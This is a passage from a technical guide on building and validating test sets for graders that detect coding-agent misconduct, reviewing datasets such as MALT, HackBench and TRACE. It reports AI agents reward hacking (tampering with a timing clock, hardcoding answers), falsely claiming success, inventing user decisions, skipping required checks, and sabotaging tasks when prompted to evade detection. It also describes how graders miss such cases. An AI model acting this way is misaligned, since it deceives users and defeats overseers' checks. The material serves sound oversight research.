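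About 23% of those 16,118 episodes involve an agent misreporting the state of its own work, which provides a large pool of possible false successes. But the method finds only what users objected to. It misses cases where a developer quietly repaired the code. It also misses cases where the developer believed the false report, which are the ones a grader most needs to catch. The researchers also shortened long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end, so the model's input lacked some of the evidence.

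Screening with a model can also miss cases. METR says its model graders failed to flag a few obvious instances of reward hacking that it had found by other methods. In one run, the agent tampered with the clock that timed its code, and a grader based on o4-mini gave the run a cheating score of 0 out of 10.

People should read every candidate before it becomes a positive example, whichever search produced it. Reading also turns up behaviour that nobody was searching for. METR's reviewers, for example, found agents that had written known answers directly into their code, and added a label for that behaviour. Recording how each example was found is useful because if a grader found most of the positives in a test set, that grader will look good on the set, and so will others that make similar mistakes.

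### What MALT contains

METR's MALT dataset (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research. They cover 403 tasks in 86 families of related tasks. METR looked for reward hacking using anomalous scores, keywords and some screening by models, and people reviewed every positive example.

| Group | Runs | Reviewed by people? |
|---|---:|---|
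| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 | yes |
| Runs by agents instructed to misbehave | 1,505 | yes |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | yes |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | no |

The natural runs have 184 labels in total, and one run can have several. Of these labels, 103 are for reward hacking, 32 for giving up with ample resources left, 15 for reasoning about the task in a way that might precede underperformance, and 34 for miscellaneous behaviour such as hardcoded answers. METR's summary table shows that the 103 reward-hacking labels belong to 98 different runs, though they are often described as 103 examples. Five runs have one label for bypassing constraints and another for ignoring instructions. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the 98 runs.

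METR warns against treating its label frequencies as base rates, so dividing 98 by 10,919 doesn't show that agents hack 0.9% of the time. Reviewers read some runs because a score or a word had drawn attention to them, and some tasks can produce an anomalous score while others can't. The frequencies therefore depend on the choice of runs and tasks as well as on the agents. For the same reason, o3's 44 runs don't show how much more often it cheats than the other models.

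METR also searched for sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance, and found no natural examples of sabotage, selective refusal, withholding the final answer or imitating a weaker model. All the examples of these come from agents that were instructed to do them. Agents did give up in some natural runs, but those may have innocent explanations. The lack of natural examples isn't strong evidence that none occurred, because an agent that deliberately does badly can produce the same transcript as one that can't do the task. Detecting the difference may require comparing an agent's results across many tasks. For now, natural transcripts can be used to measure how often a sandbagging grader raises false alarms, but not how much severe sandbagging it would catch.

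Wrong labels among the unreviewed negatives can make a good grader look imprecise. METR expects about 6% of these 8,229 labels to be wrong, which is roughly 494 runs and nearly three times the 171 natural positives. A perfect grader tested on the unreviewed negatives and the natural positives would flag about 665 runs, but 494 of those flags would count as errors, giving it a measured precision of 26%. METR avoids this problem by testing graders only on the reviewed runs. Anyone reusing the dataset can avoid it the same way, or reduce it by reviewing more runs.

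The 6% is uncertain because it is based on the reviewed runs, while most of the unreviewed runs come from older models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 runs that people confirmed as benign, but only 4 of the 8,229 unreviewed runs. In the summary table, 65 of the two models' 1,053 reviewed runs (6.2%) have some behaviour label, which may be the source of the estimate. Only 27 of those 65 concern reward hacking. If so, a reward-hacking grader would be tested on about 210 mislabelled negatives instead of 494, which is still twice the number of known cases.

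The groups also differ in how often the agent's reasoning is visible. It is missing from 53 of the 98 reward-hacking runs, compared with 2 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs. This is partly because the data doesn't include o3's reasoning. A rule that flagged every run without visible reasoning would catch 54% of the reward hacking at a false positive rate of 0.2%, without checking anything the agent did. A grader that follows written instructions has no obvious reason to use this rule, but one trained on the data could easily learn it.

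### A study of 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, tried to measure how often misconduct occurs in ordinary use. It covers about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own coding work. The researchers read individual sessions and picked two behaviours to study. "Overselling", which includes false success, means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening or skipping a required check without the user's permission.

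In one overselling case that is easy to recognise as misconduct, an agent asked the user sixteen planning questions through a broken tool that returned only blank answers. The agent wrote down a specific decision for each question and presented the list as the user's choices. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, which counts as overselling under the rubric but not as severe, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it had never seen the linked page, which was behind a login.

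To find such cases at scale, the researchers had Claude Fable draft a rubric for each behaviour from a description and annotated transcripts, then revised the drafts by hand. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read a sample of the cases flagged as severe, compared the verdicts with a small set of hand labels, and rewrote the rubrics. After several rounds, they added GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptic. For each case flagged as severe, it wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. The final grader, Claude Opus 5, could mark a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, but only on strong evidence from the transcript.

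| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's introduction gives a rate of "around 2%" for each behaviour across the 8,600 sessions, but that rate holds only for SWE-chat. The rate for both sources combined is about 1.1%. The sources differ enough that neither figure should be applied to coding agents in general. One user's sessions contained almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules that the agent could break. Monitor evasion can only occur in sessions with required checks, so its rate depends on how many users set such rules as well as on how the agents behave.

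These percentages measure how often a grader tuned to avoid false alarms reported a severe case. The sceptical model checked only the sessions that the first grader had flagged, so it could remove false positives but not recover missed cases. The true rate of severe cases may well be higher. The study offers around 180 candidate positives for a team building a test set, but people should read each one before treating the verdict as a reference label.

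### When people read only the flagged runs

This kind of checking can mislead badly. In a small example, a grader screens 1,000 runs and flags 50. People read all 50 and confirm 30 as positives. They also read 95 of the 950 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find 2 more positives.

| | Runs | Read | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
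| Not flagged | 950 | 95 | 2 | 20 |

The grader's recall is about 60%. The readers found 32 positives, 30 of which the grader had flagged, but they read every flagged run and only a tenth of the others. Each of the two positives they found among the unflagged runs therefore represents about ten, so the grader missed about 20 of roughly 50 positives. Dividing 30 by 32 ignores this sampling and gives a recall of 94%. If the readers had read only the flagged runs, they would have found no misses, and recall would have appeared to be 100%. The precision of 60% is correct either way, because it depends only on the flagged runs.

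With the same correction, the estimated base rate is 5%, or 50 positives in 1,000 runs. Counting only confirmed flags would give 3%, and dividing the 32 known positives by the 145 runs that people read would give 22%.

With only two positives in a sample of this size, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to nearly 70, which puts recall between about 30% and 90%. Reading more unflagged runs narrows the range. If the grader gives scores, it usually helps to read a larger share of the runs just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and to weight each positive by the number of runs it stands for. The sample still needs a few runs with very low scores, because a grader can give a real case a very low score, as with the tampered clock.

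Tang and colleagues checked for missed cases by having two people read 30 whole sessions and rate, from 0 to 2, how completely the model had captured the episodes in each. The average was 1.77. This is reassuring about objections that users put in writing, but the rating can't be converted into recall, and 30 sessions out of 20,574 is a small sample.

### Repeated trials

Once a search finds a task on which agents cheat, the quickest way to get more examples of cheating is to run that task again. Ten more trials might produce eight more examples, but they won't be independent. If the agent's workspace contains an answer file, the agent will open that same file in most of the trials. A grader will then probably get all eight right or all eight wrong, depending on whether it recognises that the file is off limits.

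A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. With n runs in total, m runs per task, and a correlation ρ between the grader's errors on two runs of the same task, the set is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For 100 runs with 10 per task and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 18. With no correlation it would be 100, and with perfect correlation 10, one for each task. MALT averages 27 runs per task, so its 10,919 transcripts contain much less independent evidence than the total suggests.

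User sessions can also resemble one another, even when nobody repeats a task. Tang and colleagues found that problems persist across neighbouring sessions in the same repository, where the code, the instructions and often the user stay the same. So a team should spread its examples over many tasks, repositories and users before adding more from any one of them. It should also keep all the runs of a task, or all the sessions from a repository, on the same side of the split when it sets aside transcripts for the final test. Otherwise the people adjusting the grader's instructions will already have seen near-copies of the test cases.

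## Producing examples by prompting, injection and editing

A search of real runs may turn up too few positive examples, or none, as happened when METR looked for natural sabotage. A team can produce them instead. The methods range from running ordinary agents and sorting the results to having a language model write the whole transcript without running any tools. More interference usually gives the team more control over what the transcript contains but leaves less of the agent's own behaviour in it. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most interference.

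### Running stronger and weaker agents

The simplest method is to run several agents of different ability on the same tasks, a few times each, and keep both the successes and the failures. Nobody tampers with the runs, so every transcript is a natural example.

The team does not know the label in advance, because strong agents sometimes fail and weak ones sometimes pass. The provisional label comes from the task's own scoring code, which may be one of the graders the team wants to test. On CORE-Bench, the benchmark's scoring code would have labelled many correct runs as failures. People therefore have to check samples of both the passes and the failures.

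A grader can also guess the label from which agent produced the transcript. Suppose the stronger agent passes 80 of its 100 runs and the weaker one passes 20 of 100. A useless grader that recognises the stronger agent's writing style, and passes all of that agent's runs and no others, gets a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Calculating the rates separately for each agent exposes the problem, because the grader passes all of the stronger agent's failures and none of the weaker agent's successes. Choosing tasks that each agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails also helps.

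This method requires only running the agent and checking the transcripts, and it produces plenty of ordinary failures. It's less useful for producing misconduct, since a weaker agent isn't necessarily less honest.

### Telling the agent to misbehave

A team can prompt agents to produce behaviour they rarely show otherwise. METR wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, for several kinds of deliberate underperformance. In some prompts, METR told the agent to sabotage its task, and in others to refuse certain subjects or imitate a weaker model. It also told the agent not to get caught through its code or its answers. This produced MALT's 1,505 prompted runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR chose that model because Anthropic's interface exposed its raw reasoning and because it followed these instructions far more consistently than DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen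 models.

The agent's reasoning often mentioned the instruction. In one run it began a sentence with "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task", and a grader could reach the right verdict from that phrase alone. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 change the phrase to "I want to sabotage this task" and leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged. METR ran the same editing pass over every reasoning trace in the dataset, including those from unprompted runs, because otherwise any quirks of the editing model would have appeared only in the prompted runs. It told the editor to return the text unchanged if it needed no edits.

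METR then reviewed 100 runs and found no incorrect edits, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. METR describes an incorrect edit as one that altered an unprompted run or changed the wrong phrase in a prompted one, so this check may be weak evidence about whether the editor missed any giveaways. In one of METR's published examples, the agent still reasons after editing that it should sabotage the task because it is related to cybersecurity, which is arguably a giveaway. An agent acting on its own motives could conceivably write that, but it reads as if the agent is applying a rule it was given.

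The instruction doesn't reliably give the right label either. One agent was supposed to sabotage only evaluation tasks, but it decided that its task was meant for training and set out to solve it properly. Another noted that it should refuse cybersecurity tasks, but it decided that the credentials it had found were fictional and handed over the password. Labels based on the prompts would have been wrong for both runs, so people have to read prompted runs too.

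METR reports that asking models to reward hack "did not work very well" and that it ended up with few examples despite substantial effort, though it doesn't give a success rate. MALT's reward hacking examples are therefore mostly natural, while its severe sandbagging examples all come from prompted runs. If a grader does better on one behaviour than on the other, the difference may come partly from how METR obtained the examples.

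In MALT, the identity of the model can also give away the label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted runs, while Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 produced nearly all the runs that people confirmed as benign, so a trained grader could learn to recognise the model instead of the behaviour. METR found that telling its graders which model produced a run made no difference to their sandbagging results, which is some reassurance about graders that only follow written instructions. A cleaner design would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the prompt for bad behaviour, using a neutral system prompt in the second case, and hide the system prompt from the grader in both.

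Each prompted example requires one full agent run, one editing pass and one human review. Attempts in which the agent ignores the instruction add to this work.

### Injecting a fault during the run

An agent that receives a general instruction to misbehave chooses when and how to do it. To control this more tightly, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, interfere at chosen points in a run. Their subject is systems in which several agents with different roles pass messages to one another, for example one that writes a solution and one that checks it. Their procedure has three stages:

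1. Run the system on a task with as little randomness as possible, and keep the run only if it succeeds.
2. Write an injection plan that names one or more agents and the errors each should make, then run the task again. When a named agent's turn comes, a language model called the manipulator either alters what the agent reads or replaces what it wrote. The rest of the system carries on from there.
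3. Keep the new run only if it fails, and use the injection plan as its label.

The possible errors come from a list of 14 that other researchers compiled from more than 150 real failures. The list includes departing from an assigned role, withholding information from another agent and skipping a check. The procedure produced 9,533 labelled failures using six multi-agent systems and six sets of tasks, without anyone reading logs to find the faults.

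In the refund example, the manipulator could change the amount in the refund call from $40 to $400. The payment tool would then pay out $400, and the agent would react to that result. The rest of the transcript is a genuine response to the fault, so nobody has to work out what else should change.

The label is less certain when the manipulator alters what an agent reads, because the agent may ignore the alteration or make some other mistake. Replacing the agent's output guarantees that the transcript contains the faulty text, but the run may still fail for another reason. Kong and colleagues try to rule this out by starting from successes and setting each agent's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. Temperature 0 often leaves some variation, so it's worth rerunning the unmodified system to see how often it fails anyway. Suppose it fails in 10% of reruns, and the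 injected fault turns half of the other 90% into failures. Then 55% of the injected runs fail, and about 18% of those failures (10 out of 55) would have happened without the fault.

Keeping only the failures also discards every fault that didn't change the outcome. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, this rule would have discarded more than half of the faulty runs. Discarding these runs makes sense if the aim is to explain failures, but a team testing whether a grader notices a skipped identity check should keep them and label the fault separately from the outcome.

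The error categories can also be ambiguous, since a single faulty message can fit several of the 14 descriptions. Kong and colleagues gave existing models 600 held-out failures and asked which agents were at fault and which errors they had made. No model's F1 score, pooled over all the runs, exceeded 8% for getting the agent and the error right together, though the best reached about 42% for the agents alone. The task is hard, but some of the gap probably comes from the overlapping categories. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of errors is a limitation. They also had to refine the labels afterwards for systems whose structure changes during a run, so the planned error can't always be used as the final label.

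Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, use a variant that labels a single step. They pick one step uniformly at random, restart the agent from that point with a prompt describing the error it should make, and let it continue. If the run fails, they label the injected step the decisive error, meaning the earliest error from which the system cannot recover. They collected 4,800 failed runs, 1,200 for each combination of two sets of mathematics problems and two multi-agent systems.

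Choosing a step at random spreads the faults over the whole run, but real errors are not spread evenly. In Who&When, a set of 184 failures in which people marked the decisive step, the errors tend to come early. Feng and colleagues therefore also built versions of their data with most of the errors near the start, middle or end. If a grader has to locate errors and usually picks an early step, it would do well on Who&When but badly on a set where the errors come late.

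The labels are also correct only if each failure has one decisive error. Feng and colleagues point out that in practice small errors can accumulate into a large one. An agent might misread the order date, then misread the policy, and refuse a valid refund only because it did both. A label that names only one step can't describe that run correctly.

Injection requires at least one successful run, plus a rerun for each faulty version, including those the team discards. It also requires software that can intervene during a run or restore the environment to an earlier state.

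### Repairing a failed run

Injection adds an error to a successful run to make it fail. *AGENTRACER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from natural failures and searches for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The original failure goes into the test set unedited, and only the copies used for the search are altered.

A language model, DeepSeek-R1, acts as the analyser. It receives the transcript, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. According to the published algorithm, it proposes a small correction to the first step, without giving away the full solution, and the system reruns everything after that step. If the run still fails, the analyser tries the second step, then the third, until a correction leads to success. That step becomes the decisive error, and the agent that acted there becomes the responsible agent. (Anyone implementing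 this should follow the algorithm, because the equation for the same rule has success and failure the wrong way round.)

A successful repair shows that the correction was enough, but not that the original step was wrong. The analyser knows the answer, so its correction can include a hint that helps the agent with a later step. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order correctly at step 2 and miscalculates the amount at step 6. If the "corrected" step 2 includes a reminder to subtract the delivery fee, the agent may get the amount right, and the search will then wrongly label step 2 as the error. Because the search starts at the beginning and stops at the first success, this mistake always moves the label earlier.

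Chance can also make the search stop too early. If a rerun with a useless correction succeeds 10% of the time, and ten harmless steps come before the real error, this will happen in about 65% of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the reruns are independent). A careful team would rerun each step several times with the correction and several times with the original action, then look for a clear difference in success rates.

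The prompt that Zhang and colleagues published also differs from the algorithm, because it has the analyser itself name the mistaken step and suggest a fix. If the pipeline tests only the steps that the analyser names, it may find a correction that works without ruling out that an earlier one would also have worked.

Full searches take a lot of computation. For a 55-step run with the decisive error at step 30, the algorithm needs 30 reruns and about 1,185 further steps, more than 21 times the original run's length. With five repetitions per step, the total is more than 100 times that length. The environment also has to return to its earlier state before each attempt, which is easy for a mathematics problem but not for a live website.

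The resulting dataset has 2,476 runs with a labelled error step: 1,288 from coding, 630 from mathematics and 558 from general tasks such as web research. It includes repaired failures and successful runs that Zhang and colleagues broke by injecting errors. Repair works only when the outcome was bad and a correction could improve it, so it can't locate misconduct in a run that passed.

### Editing a finished transcript

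Rerunning a long job for every example may be impractical, and an agent may refuse to produce the behaviour. An editor can instead insert the behaviour into a finished transcript and change the later text to match. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, used this method to build HackBench, a test of whether graders can find reward hacking in long machine-learning research runs.

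Their agents, driven by GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, worked on 13 research tasks through a plain command line. In preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as inventing results or reporting only the most favourable random seeds. So the researchers drew up a list of eight types of hack and inserted examples in three stages:

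1. Take a real transcript with the agent's commands, its reasoning and the output of the terminal.
2. Choose a type of hack from the list and insert commands that carry it out, leaving the rest of the transcript alone.
3. Update the later terminal output wherever the inserted commands would have affected it, without changing the task, the original commands or any unrelated output.

For example, if the inserted command overwrites a results file, any later output that displays the file has to show the new numbers.

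GLM-5.2 edited the transcripts. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, checked whether the inserted commands were reward hacking and whether the later output was consistent with them. People decided the cases in which the two models gave different answers. This saves a lot of reading, but people don't see the cases in which both models make the same mistake. Having people review a small random sample of the cases in which the models gave the same answer would show how often that happens.

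The inserted commands are known exactly, which is a big advantage for testing localization, but the original run may already contain a hack that nobody noticed. A grader that finds it will be penalized for a false positive. The edited run can also be inconsistent, because the third stage updates the terminal output but keeps the agent's original commands. For example, the agent may go on tuning its model as before after its score has suddenly jumped.

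HackBench contains 128 of these edited runs and 41 with natural hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found candidates for the natural group by reading each transcript in eight chunks, and people audited those candidates. A typical transcript is over a million characters long. The median run has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. One run has 383 hacking commands, 29% of all those in the benchmark.

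The grader receives a transcript with numbered commands and returns the numbers of those that belong to the hack. Li and colleagues calculate precision, recall and F1 for each run and then average them across runs, so the run with 383 hacking commands has the same weight as any other. They tested some of the same models that they had used to build the benchmark.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Part in building HackBench |
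|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.68 | 72.64 | 64.88 | none |
| Muse Wonder | 67.87 | 64.98 | 61.47 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.84 | 68.55 | 52.99 | screened for natural hacks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.72 | 54.59 | 52.47 | checked the edits |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.20 | 57.87 | 50.90 | checked the edits, ran as an agent |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.40 | 32.96 | 32.33 | made the edits, ran as an agent |

An F1 of 64.88 is a bit better than it may seem, because one false alarm can lower the score a lot. In a run with one hacking command, a grader that finds it but also flags one innocent command has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Still, Claude Opus 5 misses more than a quarter of the hacking commands in an average run.

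Models that took part in the construction could have had an advantage, because the checkers help decide which hacks count and the screener decides which natural hacks people see. Any advantage wasn't enough to put those models at the top. GLM-5.2 wrote the inserted hacks but came last of the eight models tested, so being able to write a hack doesn't mean a model can find one among hundreds of commands.

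All 169 runs in HackBench contain a hack, so these scores measure how well a grader locates hacks but can't show how often it would accuse an honest agent. The scores in the table also combine natural and edited runs. About three quarters of the runs are edited, so a grader could do much worse on the natural ones without its average falling far.

### Editing the refund run

The successful refund run from the opening example shows how much a single edit can affect. To create a false success, we remove the refund call but keep the agent's claim that the money is on its way. We'll assume the refund was $40, the payment tool returned the reference number R-118, and the agent then looked up the order again and sent a confirmation email.

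The identity check and the policy lookup come before the refund call, so they can stay. A sentence such as "I'll process the refund now" can stay too, since agents sometimes announce an action and then fail to take it. Almost everything after that point has to change.

| Part of the record | Original run | Edited run |
|---|---|---|
| Refund call | requests $40 | removed |
| Result of the refund call | payment confirmed, R-118 | removed |
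| Agent's next reasoning | notes that the payment went through | removed or rewritten |
| Result of the second order lookup | "refunded" | no refund, or remove the lookup |
| Confirmation email | gives $40 and R-118 | gives $40 but no reference |
| Result of the email call | "sent", with a copy of the text | the new text, or an error if the tool requires a reference |
| Closing message | money on its way, R-118 | money on its way |
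| Customer's reply | thanks the agent and mentions a pending credit | thanks the agent |
| Order database | refund "processed" | no refund |
| Payment log | one payment of $40 | no payment |
| Official result | pass | fail |
| Run statistics | original step numbers, times and call count | renumbered, with no unexplained gap and one call fewer |

If the editor also removes the second lookup, its call has to go along with its result, and the call count falls by two.

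Some of these choices affect the label as well as the consistency. If the second lookup stays and shows no refund, the agent's claim to the customer contradicts evidence it has seen, which is more serious than a false claim by an agent that forgot to make the call and never checked. If R-118 stays in the closing message, the agent has also invented a reference number, so the run contains two faults. If the email tool returns an error, the agent is also ignoring a failed call. The editor should decide which fault the example is meant to show and remove the others.

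The finished example gets the same labels as the false success in the opening example, where the refund tool returned an error. The finished example contains no error message, so a grader that mostly looks for ignored error messages would catch the opening example but could easily miss this one. A test set should probably have both.

If the simulated shop is still available, replaying the run is safer than writing the tool results by hand. A program can drop the refund call, send the remaining calls to a fresh copy of the shop and record what comes back, so the statuses and logs will be right. The messages still need editing, because the agent and the customer wrote them after the refund was paid in the original run. Replaying a research run that trained models for hours would take far more computing time, so it makes sense to have one language model write the changed output and a second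 one check it.

### Writing the whole transcript

In the last method, a model writes the whole transcript, so no real run is needed. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a dataset of complete coding sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5, including the user's messages, the tool calls and invented tool results.

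The writing model worked inside Claude Code. It had a list of 54 types of reward hack, a web search tool for finding realistic software problems, and a spare directory for notes, so it wouldn't lose track of a long story. It was told to write hacks that emerged gradually and took some thought to detect. For the benign sessions, the model picked a specific type of hack and wrote a session that didn't contain it, but where a reader would have to think to be sure. Programs then checked the format, the realism of the conversation and whether a reader could detect the hack. The results helped decide which sessions went to human reviewers.

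Three software engineers who use coding agents in their daily work reviewed the sessions independently and accepted about 81% of them. The final dataset has 517 sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without, averaging about 26 messages each. The engineers' agreement on whether a session contained a hack was 0.776 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

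Human review is essential here because a session may not match the instructions used to write it. A model prompted to write a subtle hack may produce something harmless, or it may include an unrequested shortcut in a session meant to be benign. The tool results also need checking because no program ran, and a transcript can report that a test passed when the code shown would have failed it. Running the important pieces of code would catch some of these errors.

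The engineers rejected more sessions in the subjective categories, such as changes that make code look simpler or more complex to satisfy a metric. Rejecting doubtful sessions makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer borderline cases on which graders are likely to disagree.

Deshpande and colleagues had models judge either a single session or a group of up to ten sessions that they could compare. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, scoring 63% with groups and 45% with single sessions. Models did better when a larger share of the sessions in a group were benign. They had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code.

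The paper's introduction describes the 63% as the share of hacks the model detected, but the paper defines it as a macro-F1 score for the two answers, "hack" and "no hack". Random guessing would score about 50% on a set with roughly equal numbers of each. If the single-session test was balanced like the full dataset, the score of 45% was slightly worse than guessing, which could happen if the model gave the same answer most of the time. Separate true and false positive rates would show which answer it gave more often.

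These transcripts are easy to generate because they need no working environment and the writer can choose any scenario. Reviewing them takes most of the effort. The sessions are short compared with HackBench's million-character transcripts, so they don't test whether a grader can find one bad command in a very long run.

### Choosing a method

A team that needs examples of ordinary failures may need only to run agents of different ability. For rare misconduct, the team can run a short trial to see whether the agent will produce it when prompted. Injection works well when a program can introduce the fault and the environment is cheap to rerun, while editing is more practical for long, expensive runs. Fully written transcripts are useful for trying out a grader's instructions, but they are weak evidence of how the grader will perform on real agents.

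A team should record how it produced each transcript and attach the original run if there was one. The team can then report the grader's results separately for each method and drop a method's transcripts if they later turn out to be flawed.

| Method | What the team knows from the start | What people still have to check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger and weaker agents | which agent ran, and the official score | whether the score is right; whether the agent's identity predicts the label | ordinary runs |
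| Prompting | what the agent was supposed to do | whether it did it; leftover mentions of the instruction | one run per attempt, plus editing and review |
| Injection during the run | where the interference occurred and what fault it aimed at | whether the fault appeared and caused the failure | a successful run, then a rerun per fault |
| Repairing a failure | that the run failed, and which correction rescued it | whether the original step was wrong; whether the rescue was luck | many reruns per example |
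| Editing a finished transcript | exactly which text the editor added or removed | later messages and results; faults already in the original | careful editing and checking, but no full rerun |
| Writing the whole transcript | what the writer was supposed to include | everything, including whether the tool results are possible | human review |

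## Whether produced examples resemble real behaviour

A grader that catches 95% of a team's produced examples will catch about 95% of real cases only if the real cases are equally easy to detect. They may not be, because a produced example can contain the wrong kind of fault, a fault that is too obvious, or one in an unusual place in the run. The text can also show traces of editing or the style of the model that wrote it, and the agent's later steps may not react to the inserted act. These problems often make a grader look better than it is, but can also make it look worse.

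### The wrong kinds of fault

Total variation distance measures how much two sets differ in their mix of kinds. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each kind's shares in the two sets. Suppose 80% of a refund agent's real faults are refunds it never made and 20% are refunds of the wrong amount, while a team's injected faults are split 20/80. Both differences are 0.6, so the distance is 0.6. The team would have to swap 60% of its injected faults for the other kind to match the real mix. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if no kind occurs in both sets.

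If the grader catches 90% of the missing refunds and 50% of the wrong amounts, its recall is 58% on the injected set and 82% on the real faults. The mismatch makes the grader look worse in this case. The team can correct for this by weighting the recall for each kind of fault by its share of the real faults, as long as injected faults are as hard to catch as real ones of the same kind. Weighting can't help at a distance of 1, because the injected set then has no examples of the kinds that really occur.

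Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, found a distance of 1 between injected faults and real incidents. They studied agents that look for the causes of errors in databases, such as a revenue figure that is a few percent too low. The faults are in the data pipeline rather than in a transcript, so the agent looking for them is roughly in a grader's position. Programs injected faults such as duplicate keys and wrongly joined tables. The real incidents came with the state before the repair, which reproduced the problem, and the state after it, which didn't.

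The first comparison used three models and one family of databases, with 258 runs on injected faults and 60 on real incidents (10 incidents, attempted twice by each model). Almost all the real incidents were queries that produced no error message but whose logic didn't match what the analyst wanted. The injected faults were all of other kinds, and some produced errors or failing tests. The total variation distance between the injected and real distributions of symptom types was 0.67. The number of links between symptom and cause also differed a lot.

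The second comparison tested three newer models on 40 real incidents from 10 databases. Each model also attempted 64 tasks with injected faults twice, for a total of 128 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 39 of the real incidents, and the other two models completed all 40.

| Comparison | Model | Correct cause, injected faults | Correct cause, real incidents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
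| First | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| First | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns each time. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. These models also differ so much in ability that almost any reasonable test might rank them this way. Kwok and colleagues don't claim that rankings carry over in general.

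The scores themselves differed between the injected faults and the real incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the real incidents, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 41% to 5%. The gap between the two models was 27 points on the injected faults and 92 points on the real incidents. Some of this difference may have nothing to do with injection, because the injected tasks in the second comparison also covered databases from outside the family that the real incidents came from. The first comparison avoids that problem but has only 10 incidents, so a single incident can change a model's score by 10 points.

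### Faults that are too obvious

Even when the kinds match, a produced fault can be easier to notice than a real one. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested this by having 12 language models review code for computer chips. Each of the 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug made by a code-writing model, and a version in which a program had changed one operator. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the changed operator in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They rejected about the same share of correct designs in both conditions (22% and 21%).

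Recall was 94% for real bugs and 98% for inserted ones, so the reviewers missed real bugs three times as often. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is a single visible mistake, while a model's own bug is in code the model wrote to look right. Chip modules are far shorter than most agent transcripts, so the size of the effect may differ for transcripts.

The same study shows how easily wrong labels can mimic this effect. At first, the bugs from one code generator seemed especially hard to find, because most reviewers missed 30 to 50% of them. But all the misses were in three modules that were logically correct and had failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled delays. A team should therefore check the labels of its natural examples before concluding that its produced ones are too easy.

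An agent's intent also seems to affect how realistic its faults are. In *BugPilot* (2025), a coding agent told to insert bugs produced ones that lacked variety and were typically far simpler than real bugs. The bugs it caused by accident while adding a feature were harder for all three models tested. A team that needs ordinary failures may therefore do better to give its agent difficult tasks than to tell it to fail. This doesn't help a team that needs examples of deliberate misconduct.

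METR says that the prompted examples in MALT are often obvious and that agents might find subtler strategies under some circumstances. METR made little effort beyond basic prompting to get subtler behaviour, so grader accuracy on MALT may overestimate accuracy in practice. It also warns that the extensive editing makes the prompted runs different from ordinary ones.

METR concludes that a strong result on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. A grader that does well on MALT could still miss real sabotage, which may be subtler or leave no sign in any single transcript. Some of the labelled behaviour could also be harmless, so a grader that ignores it hasn't necessarily missed anything important. For example, an agent may reason about how its task works without intending to underperform.

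### The position of the fault and the length of the run

A grader can sometimes get the right answer from the structure of a run without understanding what happened. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how much a grader can get right from structure alone. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and code checked the final state of the database. The main set had 660 runs, of which 596 failed and 64 succeeded, and nobody had injected anything into them.

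The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones. It compares two simple scores, the length of a run's transcript and its number of steps, with a detector that reads the agent's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its next output).

| Score based on | All runs | Airline | Shop |
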